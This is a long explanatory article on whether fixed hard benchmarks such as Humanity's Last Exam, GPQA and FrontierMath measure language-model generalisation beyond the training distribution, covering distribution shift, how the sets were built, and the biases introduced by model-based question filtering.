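# Evaluating generalisation beyond the training distribution with fixed hard question sets

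## What does it mean to test a model outside its training distribution?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence models. Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and then answer questions. Several of their best-known benchmarks are fixed hard question sets, such as Humanity's Last Exam, which spans many academic disciplines, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The makers of these sets wrote or chose the questions to be difficult for the models of the day, and the questions do not change after release. Readers often take a high score on these sets as evidence that a model's ability carries over to problems unlike those in its training data. That interpretation draws on ideas from statistics and psychological testing, most of them older than language models.

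*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and treats each one as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the official answer. We have to infer the phenomenon because we can inspect only the task and the metric.

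### Error under P and error under Q

To find out whether a model has learned more than the particular examples it was trained on, researchers traditionally set aside a random part of their data before training and test the model on it afterwards. The test set shares no examples with the training set but comes from the same source. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reports that this random split was for decades the ordinary way to measure generalisation in language processing. Scores on such tests rose quickly. On GLUE, a suite of language tasks, they went from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year. Over the same period, other studies found that models with excellent scores on random splits failed when the genre, sentence length or phrasing of the task changed.

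The notion of a distribution explains how both findings can hold. A distribution assigns to every possible pair of a question x and its right answer y a probability of turning up. The training distribution, P, is the population of examples from which one can think of the training data as a sample. For a model f, the expected error under P is

Err(f, P) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y, when (x, y) comes from P.

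Suppose that n held-out questions come independently from P and that the model has not trained on them. Each then has probability Err(f, P) of going wrong, so the share of wrong answers has Err(f, P) as its expected value, and with more questions the share settles closer to it. Now let Q be some other distribution, for instance the questions that users will ask next year. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, splits the error under Q into two terms:

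Err(f, Q) = Err(f, P) + Δ,

where Δ is the cost of moving from P to Q. The held-out test estimates the first term. It contains no questions from Q as such, and a million more held-out questions would leave Δ just as unknown.

Δ can be large even when the first term is tiny. In a toy case of Zhao's, every input carries two clues to a yes-or-no answer. The core clue is always right, while the accuracy of the shortcut clue depends on the environment. If, for illustration, the shortcut is right 95% of the time under P and 20% of the time under Q, a model that uses only the shortcut has an error of 5% under P and 80% under Q. A model that uses the core clue has no error under either. The five-point gap between the models on the held-out test gives no indication of the eighty-point gap under Q.

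A better training method cannot remove the problem in general either. If Q contains a region of questions to which P gives zero probability, two different rules for the answers can agree on all the training data and disagree throughout that region. Zhao shows that no learner that sees only the training data can guarantee a low error under both rules. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) states that no model can generalise when the test distribution bears no resemblance to the training distribution. Any claim of generalisation therefore depends on an assumption about what P and Q have in common, and is only as clear as that assumption.

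### Four versions of one question

"Out-of-distribution" means drawn from a population that differs from the training distribution. Writers often confuse this with three other properties of a question: being absent from the training set, being hard, and requiring a new combination of familiar skills. A small example shows how these differ. Suppose a developer trains a model from scratch on two kinds of question. Half ask, always in the same wording, for the greatest common factor of two whole numbers below 100,000, with every pair equally likely. The other half ask for the roots of a polynomial. None of the four questions below is in the training set. The first and last are adapted from *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a mathematics benchmark whose makers control both the training and the test questions.

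| What is new | Question | Answer | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the numbers | What is the greatest common factor of 21,385 and 2,961? | 329 | P |
| The setting | Two ropes are 12 m and 18 m long. What is the longest length into which both can be cut with nothing left over? | 6 m | not P |
| The difficulty | What is the greatest common factor of 75,025 and 46,368? | 1 | P |
| The combination | What is the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4? | x² + 1 | not P |

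The usual method for the number questions is Euclid's algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. The pair 21,385 and 2,961 takes three divisions. The pair 75,025 and 46,368 takes 23, the most that any pair below 100,000 can need, so a model that occasionally makes a mistake in a division will get it wrong far more often. Both pairs are equally likely under the training distribution, so the second is a hard question but still in-distribution. The rope question is easy enough for a schoolchild to do in their head, but it is out of distribution because the training data contain no word problems.

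The polynomial question needs the concept of a greatest common divisor from one half of the training and polynomial factoring from the other. Each skill appears in training, but questions that need both have probability zero under P. A question can also be both harder than the training questions and outside their range, as one with a pair of twelve-digit numbers would be.

It is simple to create inputs that are easy for people to read but outside a model's training distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories with essentially no spelling mistakes. The researchers then put one typo into each of a chosen percentage of the words. These typos hardly slow a human reader, but the misspelled words fall outside the distribution the model was trained on.

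Sun and colleagues built their training and test questions along similar lines and found that results differed by kind of novelty. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct answers) on 1,000 problems at a time. On logic puzzles it gained 61 points on new problems of the trained difficulty and 53 on harder ones. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8. When they trained two skills separately, the model improved at each, but the improvement seldom extended to problems that needed both together. On problems where the trained method no longer worked and the model needed a different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. The model is weak by present standards, so these results are little guide to what current systems can do. But a single figure for "new problems" would have averaged over very different outcomes. The study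 also includes hard in-distribution questions, since the researchers set the range of difficulty so that the untrained model got fewer than half of the training problems right.

### Kinds of shift

When P and Q differ, statisticians speak of a distribution shift. Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 generalisation experiments from 449 papers along five axes:

- the motivation for the test, for example practical use or comparison with human learning;
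- the type of generalisation, such as to new combinations, tasks, languages or subject domains;
- the type of shift between the two distributions;
- the source of the shift, natural or constructed;
- the locus of the shift, meaning the stages of a model's development between which it falls.

The third axis has a mathematical form. Any distribution over questions and answers factors as

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

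where p(x) is how often each question turns up and p(y | x) is the probability of each answer given the question. In a covariate shift the inputs change and the relation of inputs to answers stays put. The rope question is an example: it never occurs under P, but its answer would be 6 m under any distribution. In the second kind of shift the relation itself changes. Hupkes and colleagues give the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. A full shift changes both factors at once.

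The names are not standard. Hupkes and colleagues call a change in p(y | x) "label shift" and mention "concept shift" as a synonym. Zhao and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) use "label shift" for a change in how often each answer occurs and "concept shift" for a change in p(y | x). "Concept shift" is therefore the safer term for the mascara case.

A well-posed chemistry exam question has the same right answer whoever asks it, so a hard question set should differ from the training data in its questions, p(x), but not in how answers depend on them, p(y | x). This makes the test easier to interpret because, as Hupkes and colleagues point out, it is unclear which answer would count as good generalisation when p(y | x) changes (a concept shift).

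### Why the label is hard to earn for language models

The typo experiment worked because the researchers knew everything the model had been trained on. Nobody outside the developer knows this about a commercial language model. Developers first train on an enormous mixture of text, much of it from the web (the pretraining stage), then on narrower data, and usually disclose neither collection in full. When a model answers GPQA questions without further preparation, any shift is between pretraining and test. Hupkes and colleagues found that in most experiments on this kind of shift, researchers assumed that the test data differed from the training data without checking, which they call an "assumed shift". The share of such experiments grew over the five years they examined, which they attribute mainly to training corpora becoming larger and less public.

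Test questions can be absent from the training data and still come from the same population. Searching the training data for them addresses only contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data or in what the model can look up during the test. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the difference with CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. CLIP had done remarkably well on sketches, paintings and cartoons, a known weakness of earlier models trained mostly on photographs, and it still did well after researchers removed near-copies of the test images from its training data. But the training data still contained other drawings. In a web collection of about 200 million images, at least 7.9%, or 16 million, were such renditions. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 57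 million natural images alone, its performance on renditions dropped noticeably. They concluded that training at web scale had created an "illusion" of generalisation to an unfamiliar domain.

The lesson applies to text only by analogy, though the analogy is close. If a GPQA question is removed from the training data but thousands of graduate chemistry problems remain, the question is unseen but may well still be in-distribution. *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) similarly counts data from an environment missing from training as out-of-distribution only if no weighted mixture of the training environments comes close to them. By that definition, very little academic writing would be out-of-distribution for a model trained on textbooks, journals and homework forums. Text is also harder to sort into in-distribution and out-of-distribution because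 it has no boundary as visible as the one between a photograph and a drawing.

Some researchers avoid this problem by making the training set themselves. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) grouped 44,785 benchmark problems by similarity of meaning, then trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on 2,000 problems close to the centre of one group and tested them on problems at increasing distances from it. The models improved on nearby problems but got worse on the most distant ones. Distance is well defined here, but only relative to those 2,000 problems, and the experiment doesn't account for the models' pretraining data.

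Broad pretraining helps, as Zhao notes, partly because it makes fewer requests unfamiliar. This doesn't make the models worse tools, since a user who wants a correct answer has no reason to care whether the request resembles the training data. That resemblance does matter to someone who wants to know how the model will perform on questions its training data don't cover.

### Robustness and transfer

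Users care about more than one Q. Let F be a family of distributions, such as the same chemistry questions in other wordings, in other languages, or with free answers in place of multiple choice. Robustness is how little performance falls across a stated family of changes to the inputs. A common way to quantify it, which *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) adopts while conceding its many caveats, is the worst case:

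worst-case error of f = the largest value of Err(f, Q) for any Q in F.

The worst case depends heavily on which distributions F includes. Zhao observes that if F is too large, every model will fail in the worst case, because F will include distributions with arbitrary answers. A family that is too small leaves out the change that matters.

A fixed hard question set supplies one distribution, Q₁, and so one point in the family. If Q₁ belongs to F, the worst-case error is at least Err(f, Q₁). A sound test with a poor result is therefore enough to show that a model is not robust over F, whereas a good result leaves every other member of the family open. (Effective robustness, a related measure, compares a model's score under Q with the score that its performance under P would predict.)

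Transfer, a separate concept, is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. A single score cannot establish that the training caused the improvement. That requires comparing the same model with and without the training, as in the before-and-after comparisons of Sun and colleagues.

### From a score to a claim about ability

Psychologists met a version of this problem long ago, since nobody can measure intelligence or anxiety with a ruler. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. In the tradition of the psychologist Samuel Messick, which *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies to language technology, validity belongs to the inference that someone draws from a score and not to the test itself. The same set of questions can be a good basis for one conclusion and a bad basis for another. So the inference needs stating.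 For fixed hard question sets it runs roughly as follows:

1. The model answers a large share of the questions correctly.
2. It would do about as well on other questions from the same population, Q₁.
3. Q₁ lies outside the model's training distribution.
4. Success under Q₁ is good evidence of success across a wider family of unfamiliar problems.
5. Therefore the model's ability generalises beyond its training distribution.

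Steps 1 to 3 would support the narrow conclusion that the model generalises to Q₁. The broad conclusion in step 5 also requires step 4.

Step 2 depends on how the makers picked the questions. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling for any of their items. Their example is AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score there would not predict its performance on the same problems with large numbers. Of the benchmark papers, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

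*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that the lack of such evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) take a milder view in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They argue that a score at best measures performance on a particular dataset and learning problem, but that it can support broader conclusions if the extra assumptions are spelled out. They use the image benchmark ImageNet to show how results can bear on research progress. The milder view seems better because it leaves room for evidence on each step from score to conclusion.

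Difficulty is not part of the five steps, but in practice it is often used in place of step 3. For instance, *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tests a model that grades the reasoning of other models, first on the kind of mathematics it was trained on, then on easier and harder mathematics, then on GPQA, and describes the sequence as one of increasing distributional shift. GPQA covers different subjects, so it is plausibly a shift from the mathematical training data. The harder mathematics problems come from the 2024 AIME, and the only difference the paper names is that they are harder.

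## How are expert-written hard question sets made?

Inferring a general ability from a high score assumes that the model would do about as well on other questions from the same population, and that this population lies outside its training distribution. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), GPQA and FrontierMath took great care to make their questions hard and to keep models from looking up the answers, but did much less to ensure that these two assumptions hold.

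### Writing and filtering Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built HLE because the best models already scored over 90% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge that was once difficult. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, report that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors of accepted questions could also become co-authors of the paper.

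Each contributor had to supply the question, a short answer, a detailed solution, the subject and their own name and affiliation. The question had to be original or a non-trivial synthesis of published material, and a simple web search should not turn up the answer. The organisers ruled out open-ended questions so that a computer could mark the answers. About 24% of the final questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options. The rest need an exact answer, which a second language model compares with the official one. One question, for example, describes a small oval bone in the tail of hummingbirds and asks how many paired tendons it supports.

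Before any person reviewed a question, the submission system tested it on leading models, a step called model-based filtering that keeps only the questions the chosen models fail. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also attempted those without images. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one model got it right.

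The looser rule for multiple choice allows for lucky guesses. Suppose six models guess independently on a question with five options. The chance that all six miss is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so a rule that required six misses would discard nearly three quarters of the questions on which the models had no idea. The chance that at most one of them hits is

0.8⁶ + 6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 66%.

Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. Some attempts were revisions of earlier questions, because when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to adjust the question, for instance by changing the number of answer options.

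The filter guards against releasing a benchmark that models can already solve. It also makes "hard" depend on half a dozen models from 2024, whose particular weaknesses influenced which questions were included.

### Reviewing and repairing it

Phan and colleagues warn that models could fail a question that doesn't test any advanced knowledge, so they added two rounds of human review. All the reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, and they came from Outlier, a Scale AI platform, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* web page.

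In the first round, one to three reviewers scored each question from 0 (discard) to 5 (top-notch) and sent the author suggestions. They checked that the question had a single objective answer, explained its jargon and did not come from a textbook. The organisers usually wanted graduate-level questions, but they told reviewers that an easier one could be acceptable if the models got it wrong. They also allowed a handful of riddles and film trivia questions.

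The organisers estimated that a review would take three to five minutes and did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full. Reviewers were supposed to check that the official answer made sense as a possible response, but they could skip this if they lacked the background or would need more than five minutes to solve the problem. Few people can solve a graduate-level mathematics problem in five minutes, so for much of HLE the correctness of the answer depended on the question's author. The review therefore protected well against vague or subjective questions but poorly against clear questions with wrong answers. The model filter does not help with wrong answers either, because a model that solves such a question correctly is marked wrong.

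For the second round, the organisers chose people whose first-round reviews had been especially thorough. These reviewers gave low marks to easy questions that models happened to get wrong, and to questions that were difficult only because the models had no calculator and could not run code. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published in *Nature*, reports that expert review and refinement narrowed the 13,000 submissions to 6,000 candidates. From these, organisers and experts approved a private set and the public set, which now has 2,500 questions, or one for every 28 attempts.

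The public set initially had 2,700 questions. Because reviewers had not checked every solution, the organisers invited outsiders to report errors through a bug bounty that ran until March 21, 2025. They verified each report, consulting the question's author where appropriate. They also ran two audits, recruiting students from leading American universities to fully solve a sample of 200 questions in each. After the second audit, they estimated that experts would disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public set.

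The organisers also checked for questions that a model could answer by looking them up. They ran models with and without web search and flagged every question that a model got right only with search. People then reviewed these and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. In April 2025 Scale AI fixed the set at 2,500 questions, after replacing some of the deleted ones from a reserve pool. Models scored about the same as before.

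A private set consists of questions withheld from publication to check scores on the public ones. If a model scores much higher on the public questions than on private ones of equal difficulty, it has probably learned those specific public questions. HLE has two private sets. The second came from thousands of late submissions, which the organisers reviewed by hand and considered similar to the originals in difficulty and quality. In August 2025, Scale AI was not yet reporting scores on the held-out questions. The organisers also announced HLE-Rolling, a separate version that they would keep correcting and extending, for use once models reach the ceiling of the fixed set.

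### GPQA and the skilled non-expert

GPQA stands for "graduate-level Google-proof Q&A". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in these subjects wrote the questions, and GPQA's makers defined difficulty by comparing how well experts and highly skilled people from outside the subject answered them. The outsiders had unrestricted access to the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. They got 34% right, compared with 65% for the experts and the 25% expected from guessing.

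Comparing experts with non-experts protects against two kinds of bad question. If the non-experts do well, anyone can probably find the answer by searching patiently. If the experts do badly, the question may be a flawed item, meaning it is ill-posed or its official answer is wrong. HLE's search check also targeted the first problem, but it used models as the searchers and was done only after release.

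One of GPQA's makers explains the procedure in a post on the New York University website. Two experts and three non-experts attempted each question, and the team allowed one revision, after the first expert had answered. Each question took roughly two hours of work, with 30 minutes for writing it, 15 for each expert and 20 for each non-expert. Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average, and the whole dataset cost about $120,000. The non-experts could earn large bonuses for correct answers. Without these, they might have given up early, and easy questions would have looked Google-proof.

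An expert who disagrees with the official answer has not necessarily found an error, since experts make mistakes too. The team read through all the expert responses and found that in 25% of the disagreements the expert had acknowledged or described a mistake of their own. This raises the estimate of agreement from 65% to

65% + 0.25 × 35% ≈ 74%.

Up to about a quarter of all the questions the team collected could therefore be flawed. To get a cleaner set, the team selected GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that most researchers now use. A question qualified if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Zollicoffer and colleagues add the condition that most non-experts got it wrong.

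Even this selection lets some errors through. An expert can arrive at the official answer for the wrong reason. The post's author guesses that this is rare but has not measured it. Errors found after the single round of revision also stayed in. The second expert pointed out that one quantum physics question attributed a mathematical representation to a state when it belongs to a process acting on states, but the question had already been revised, so the wording was not changed.

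The published selection rules for Diamond refer only to people, but Diamond was still hard for the models of its time, with GPT-4 scoring 39% when GPQA came out. A set can therefore be hard for models even if nobody chose the questions for that purpose. GPQA's validators had to answer each question themselves, which is a stricter task than that of HLE's reviewers, who read the question alongside a proposed solution. This takes more expert time per question, and GPQA is less than a fifth the size of HLE.

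### FrontierMath and unpublished problems

FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, reports that over 70 mathematicians took part and that the problems are new and unpublished. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page divides the problems by difficulty, with Tiers 1 to 3 ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level and Tier 4 covering research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and that the hardest take several days. Since June 2026 the benchmark has had 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4.

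These levels rest mainly on the judgement of mathematicians. At a symposium for Tier 4, Epoch AI arranged for judges to assess the problems in their own fields and award a prize for the best one. Their criteria included originality, depth and how long they expected a problem to resist AI. A forecast like this can be wrong, but unlike HLE's filter, it doesn't depend on the quirks of one generation of models.

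A computer does all the marking. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, and scores one point if it is right and none otherwise. The program may run for at most 30 seconds. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) points out that the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so random guessing scores close to zero. This format removes the lucky guesses that multiple-choice tests allow, and it needs no second language model to decide whether two answers match. It also excludes problems that ask for a proof, which are much of mathematicians' work. HLE's reviewers likewise had instructions to reject most questions of the form "Give a proof of…".

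Models can run code while they work on FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI also allows web search because, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4* article, the problems are not public and there is nothing wrong with consulting mathematical papers. No FrontierMath problem can be solved by look-up alone, although some require adapting obscure knowledge. HLE's makers, by contrast, had to delete questions whose answers were easy to find.

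Epoch AI has published only twelve of the problems and normally reports scores on the private ones. OpenAI is the main exception to this secrecy, because it funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. *Thinking Machines* describes a dispute that arose when this became known, after OpenAI had reported a result for its o3 model. OpenAI had seen nearly all the problems and solutions, but not the 50 that Epoch AI kept for independent tests. Both organisations said that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on what it had seen. Before the 2026 revision, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI held back the other 20.

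Secrecy protects against contamination but makes errors harder to find, because few outsiders read the problems. Epoch AI at first estimated that 7% of its problems were faulty. In May 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The following month it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. HLE's makers had published their questions, which let them invite anyone to look for mistakes but gave up some protection against leaks.

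### The three sets compared

| | HLE | GPQA | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2,500 public questions | 448 questions, 198 of them in Diamond | 338 problems |
| Who writes | Nearly 1,000 contributors, competing for prizes | Paid experts in biology, physics and chemistry | Over 70 mathematicians |
| What "hard" is measured against | Four to six models from 2024, then reviewers' opinions | Skilled non-experts with web access | Mainly the judgement of mathematicians |
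| Answer format | Exact short answer, or a choice of five or more | Choice of four | Output of a short program |
| Checking of answers | Brief expert review, sample audits, bug bounty | Two experts attempt every question | Vetting by mathematicians, AI-assisted review in 2026 |
| Secrecy | Main set public, two private sets | Public | Twelve problems public; OpenAI has access to a subset |

Because "hard" means something different in each column, the same score on two of these sets does not represent the same achievement. A chemist may find a question easy even though o1 gets it wrong, and a model trained on chemistry journals may easily answer one that a physicist with a search engine cannot.

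### Which population do the questions represent?

HLE's contributors sent in whatever questions they liked, GPQA's experts wrote questions they thought suitable, and FrontierMath's mathematicians devised problems they expected to be difficult. None of the three pipelines draws a random sample from a defined population. A random sample of graduate chemistry questions, for example, could be drawn from all the final exams in the subject that a hundred universities set in a given year. A model's score on the sample would then estimate its score on all of those exams, with a margin of error that depends on the number of questions drawn.

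Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and engineering 4%. These shares reflect who chose to contribute, which questions survived the filter and review, and the organisers' emphasis on mathematics. They don't match the two subjects' shares of academic work or of users' questions. If a model improved by 20 points in mathematics and stayed the same in everything else, its HLE score would rise by about 8 points (0.41 × 20), which would look like progress on expert knowledge in general.

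Each pipeline does define a population in a weaker sense: the questions it would produce if its makers ran it again. If a model scored as well on HLE's private sets as on the public one, that would be good evidence that its public score holds for other questions of this kind. It would be much weaker evidence about how the model would do on a working chemist's questions, since nobody filtered those to keep the ones GPT-4o got wrong.

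None of the makers measured how far their questions lie from the training data, and for commercial models doing so would have been nearly impossible. The steps that seem relevant, such as the originality rules, the search check and the secrecy, all deal with contamination, but a question the model has never seen can still be in-distribution.

HLE's rules allow questions with published answers. The second-round reviewers were to mark down a question if a simple web search gave the answer, but not for using material from research papers, journals or books. A model may well have trained on the paper that contains the answer. The organisers also included questions that draw on contributors' own experiments, to test knowledge that is not readily indexed on the internet. These are the best candidates for questions outside the training distribution, but the organisers don't say how many there are.

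The models' failures during HLE's filtering show that its questions are hard, but not that they are far from the training data. GPQA's test with non-experts shows that its questions are beyond what an outsider can learn in half an hour, but a model trained on a large part of the scientific literature starts with knowledge much closer to an expert's.

### What HLE's makers say a high score would mean

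Phan and colleagues claim less for HLE than its name suggests. They write that a model with high accuracy would have shown that it knows current science and can match experts on questions with definite, checkable answers. It would not by itself suggest that a model can do research autonomously or is an artificial general intelligence, because HLE consists of structured academic problems and does not test open-ended research or creative problem-solving. They add that HLE may be the last academic exam that models need, but "it is far from the last benchmark for AI".

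The *Nature* version keeps these limits. It also mentions the benchmark's original name once and then uses only HLE, acknowledges that mathematics and the sciences are more heavily represented, and expresses the hope that HLE will speed the move to more dynamic, open-ended tests.

These limits are well chosen, and neither statement mentions the training distribution. The positive half of the claim, that such a model can match experts on questions with checkable answers, is less secure. It covers far more questions than HLE's process produces, and HLE's makers did not sample from that wider population. The HLE papers also give no human score to compare with the models' scores. GPQA did measure expert performance, but only in three sciences, where it was practical to find several people who could attempt the same question.

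## What happens when questions are kept because models fail them?

Keeping only questions that models fail, as in HLE, makes a set harder, but it also lowers the filtering models' scores relative to those of equally able models that were not used for filtering. The filtering raises the share of questions with wrong official answers too, because models rarely match a wrong answer and so those questions usually pass the filter.

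### Why a filtering model scores lower

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 questions. Model A has a 60% chance of solving each question in one half and no chance in the other, so it scores 30% on average. The makers run it once and drop the 300 questions it got right. Of the remaining 700, A can't solve 500, and it usually solves the other 200 but happened to miss them. On a second run, A gets about 0.6 × 200 = 120 of the 700 right, or 17.1%, although its ability hasn't changed.

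Model B also scores 30% on the whole pool, but its strengths are unrelated to A's. Dropping the questions A answered correctly removes the same proportion of B's easy questions as of its hard ones, so B still scores 30% and looks far better than A. Model C has a 60% chance on each question in the half of the pool that A cannot solve and no chance on the rest. The same filtering raises its score from 30% to 43%.

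One formula covers all three cases. Let p be A's chance of solving a question and q another model's chance, both varying from question to question. After the makers drop what A solved on one try, the other model's expected score is

mean of q − cov(p, q) / (1 − mean of p).

The covariance, cov(p, q), is positive when the two models tend to do well on the same questions, zero when their strengths are unrelated, and negative when one tends to do well where the other does badly. For A itself, it equals the variance of p, which is 0.09 here, and 0.30 − 0.09/0.70 gives the 17.1%. Selecting questions that A missed therefore also lowers the score of any model that resembles A. The selection has no effect if A has the same chance on every question, because the makers then learn nothing about a question from A's miss.

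A stricter filter lowers A's score further. If the makers kept only questions that A failed three times in a row, 32 of the 500 it can solve would remain (0.4³ = 6.4%), and A would score 3.6%.

The same mechanism explains why the models used to filter HLE's questions did not score zero on it. At release, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* attributes these scores to randomness in the models' answers, including lucky guesses. HLE's makers chose to keep such questions rather than filter more aggressively, and they warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". In the example, a successor to A with the same overall ability but unrelated strengths would score 30% where A scored 17.1%, and a reader could easily mistake the difference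 for progress.

HLE's early results suggest that this penalty was small. DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the filter, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, while o1 scored 8.0% on the full set, each with a stated margin of just over one point. If the filter had lowered o1's score much more than the scores of models not used in it, a comparable model from outside the filter should have scored well above o1. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how the two would have scored on the unfiltered submissions. Still, it makes the filter an unlikely explanation for GPT-5's later score of 25.3%. The rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 4.1% to Claude 4 Sonnet's 7.8% is closer to the kind that the warning covers.

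A single failure is weak evidence that a question is hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, so a filter that ran one of them once and kept whatever it missed would keep 2% to 4% of these easy prompts. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) reduced this risk by requiring several models to fail and by asking reviewers to give easy questions low scores.

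### Were earlier filtered sets fair?

How much a filter distorts comparisons depends on how similar models' weaknesses are, and researchers had examined this before HLE. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs of 200 kinds of object. They collected pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on ten crops of each. If either version classified any crop correctly, they discarded the picture. They also limited how often the same misclassification could appear and picked clear images by hand. For dragonflies, the filter reduced 81,413 images to 8,925, the limit reduced those to 1,452, and hand selection left 80.

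People classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, and DenseNet-121, which has a different design and played no part in the filtering, scored about 2%. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on standard ImageNet pictures of the same objects. The networks of the time evidently shared many weaknesses, so the set was hard for nearly all of them, not only for the model used to select it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this result was not guaranteed, because in an earlier language benchmark BERT's errors had not reliably carried over even to the weaker GPT-1.

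ImageNet-A's makers also measured how far their images were from ImageNet's, which HLE's makers did not do for their questions. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of the features that a neural network extracts from two collections of images. The distance between ImageNet's own validation and test sets was about 1, while the distance from ImageNet-A to either set was about 50. Some of that distance may come from using different websites as sources rather than from the filter.

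Scores then rose as designs improved. ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family, reached 6.1%. A ResNet-50 pretrained on about ten times as much data reached 11.4%. Res2Net-152 reached 22.4%, and DeiT-base, which uses the transformer architecture common in language models, reached 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues interpret the gains from new architectures as gains in robustness. That is plausible, but newer designs also resemble ResNet-50 less, and by the covariance formula a less similar model scores higher even at equal ability. ResNet-152's gain is harder to explain this way because the model is so similar to the filtering model.

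Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how filtering questions against a model affects rankings. They used 18 language models and four existing English tests, two on whether one sentence follows from another and two on common sense. For each model in turn, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the questions and removed the questions that enough of these classifiers answered correctly. They repeated this until few questions were left to remove. Then they tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

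Filtering the questions with a stronger model made the remaining set harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, one of the sentence tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Models also fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model as they did. The only ones that didn't fall were the weakest, which were already at the bottom, and none rose.

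Even without these cases, the order of the models changed from one filter to the next. Phang and colleagues suggest this was partly because the scores were so close. After strong filtering, all the models scored between 35% and 45% on the sentence tests, so a few questions could change the order. On the common-sense tests, where scores stayed further apart, the stronger models still tended to rank above the weaker ones.

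These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the effect may be different today. HLE also differs in that people wrote new questions while watching models fail. Phang and colleagues found the same tendency in ANLI, a dataset made this way. In its last two rounds, most models scored no better than chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers were trying to defeat, scored markedly worse than chance.

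Phang and colleagues suggested that a varied group of filtering models might spread the penalty. HLE's filter did use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But they thought a group of models would not fix another problem they had found. Five people had labelled each question in the sentence tests, and the stronger the filtering model, the less these people agreed about the questions that were kept. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether such questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

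### How wrong answers survive the filter

Questions with wrong official answers are more likely to be kept than sound ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked as failing. Even a small share of such questions among the submissions can therefore become a large share of the final set.

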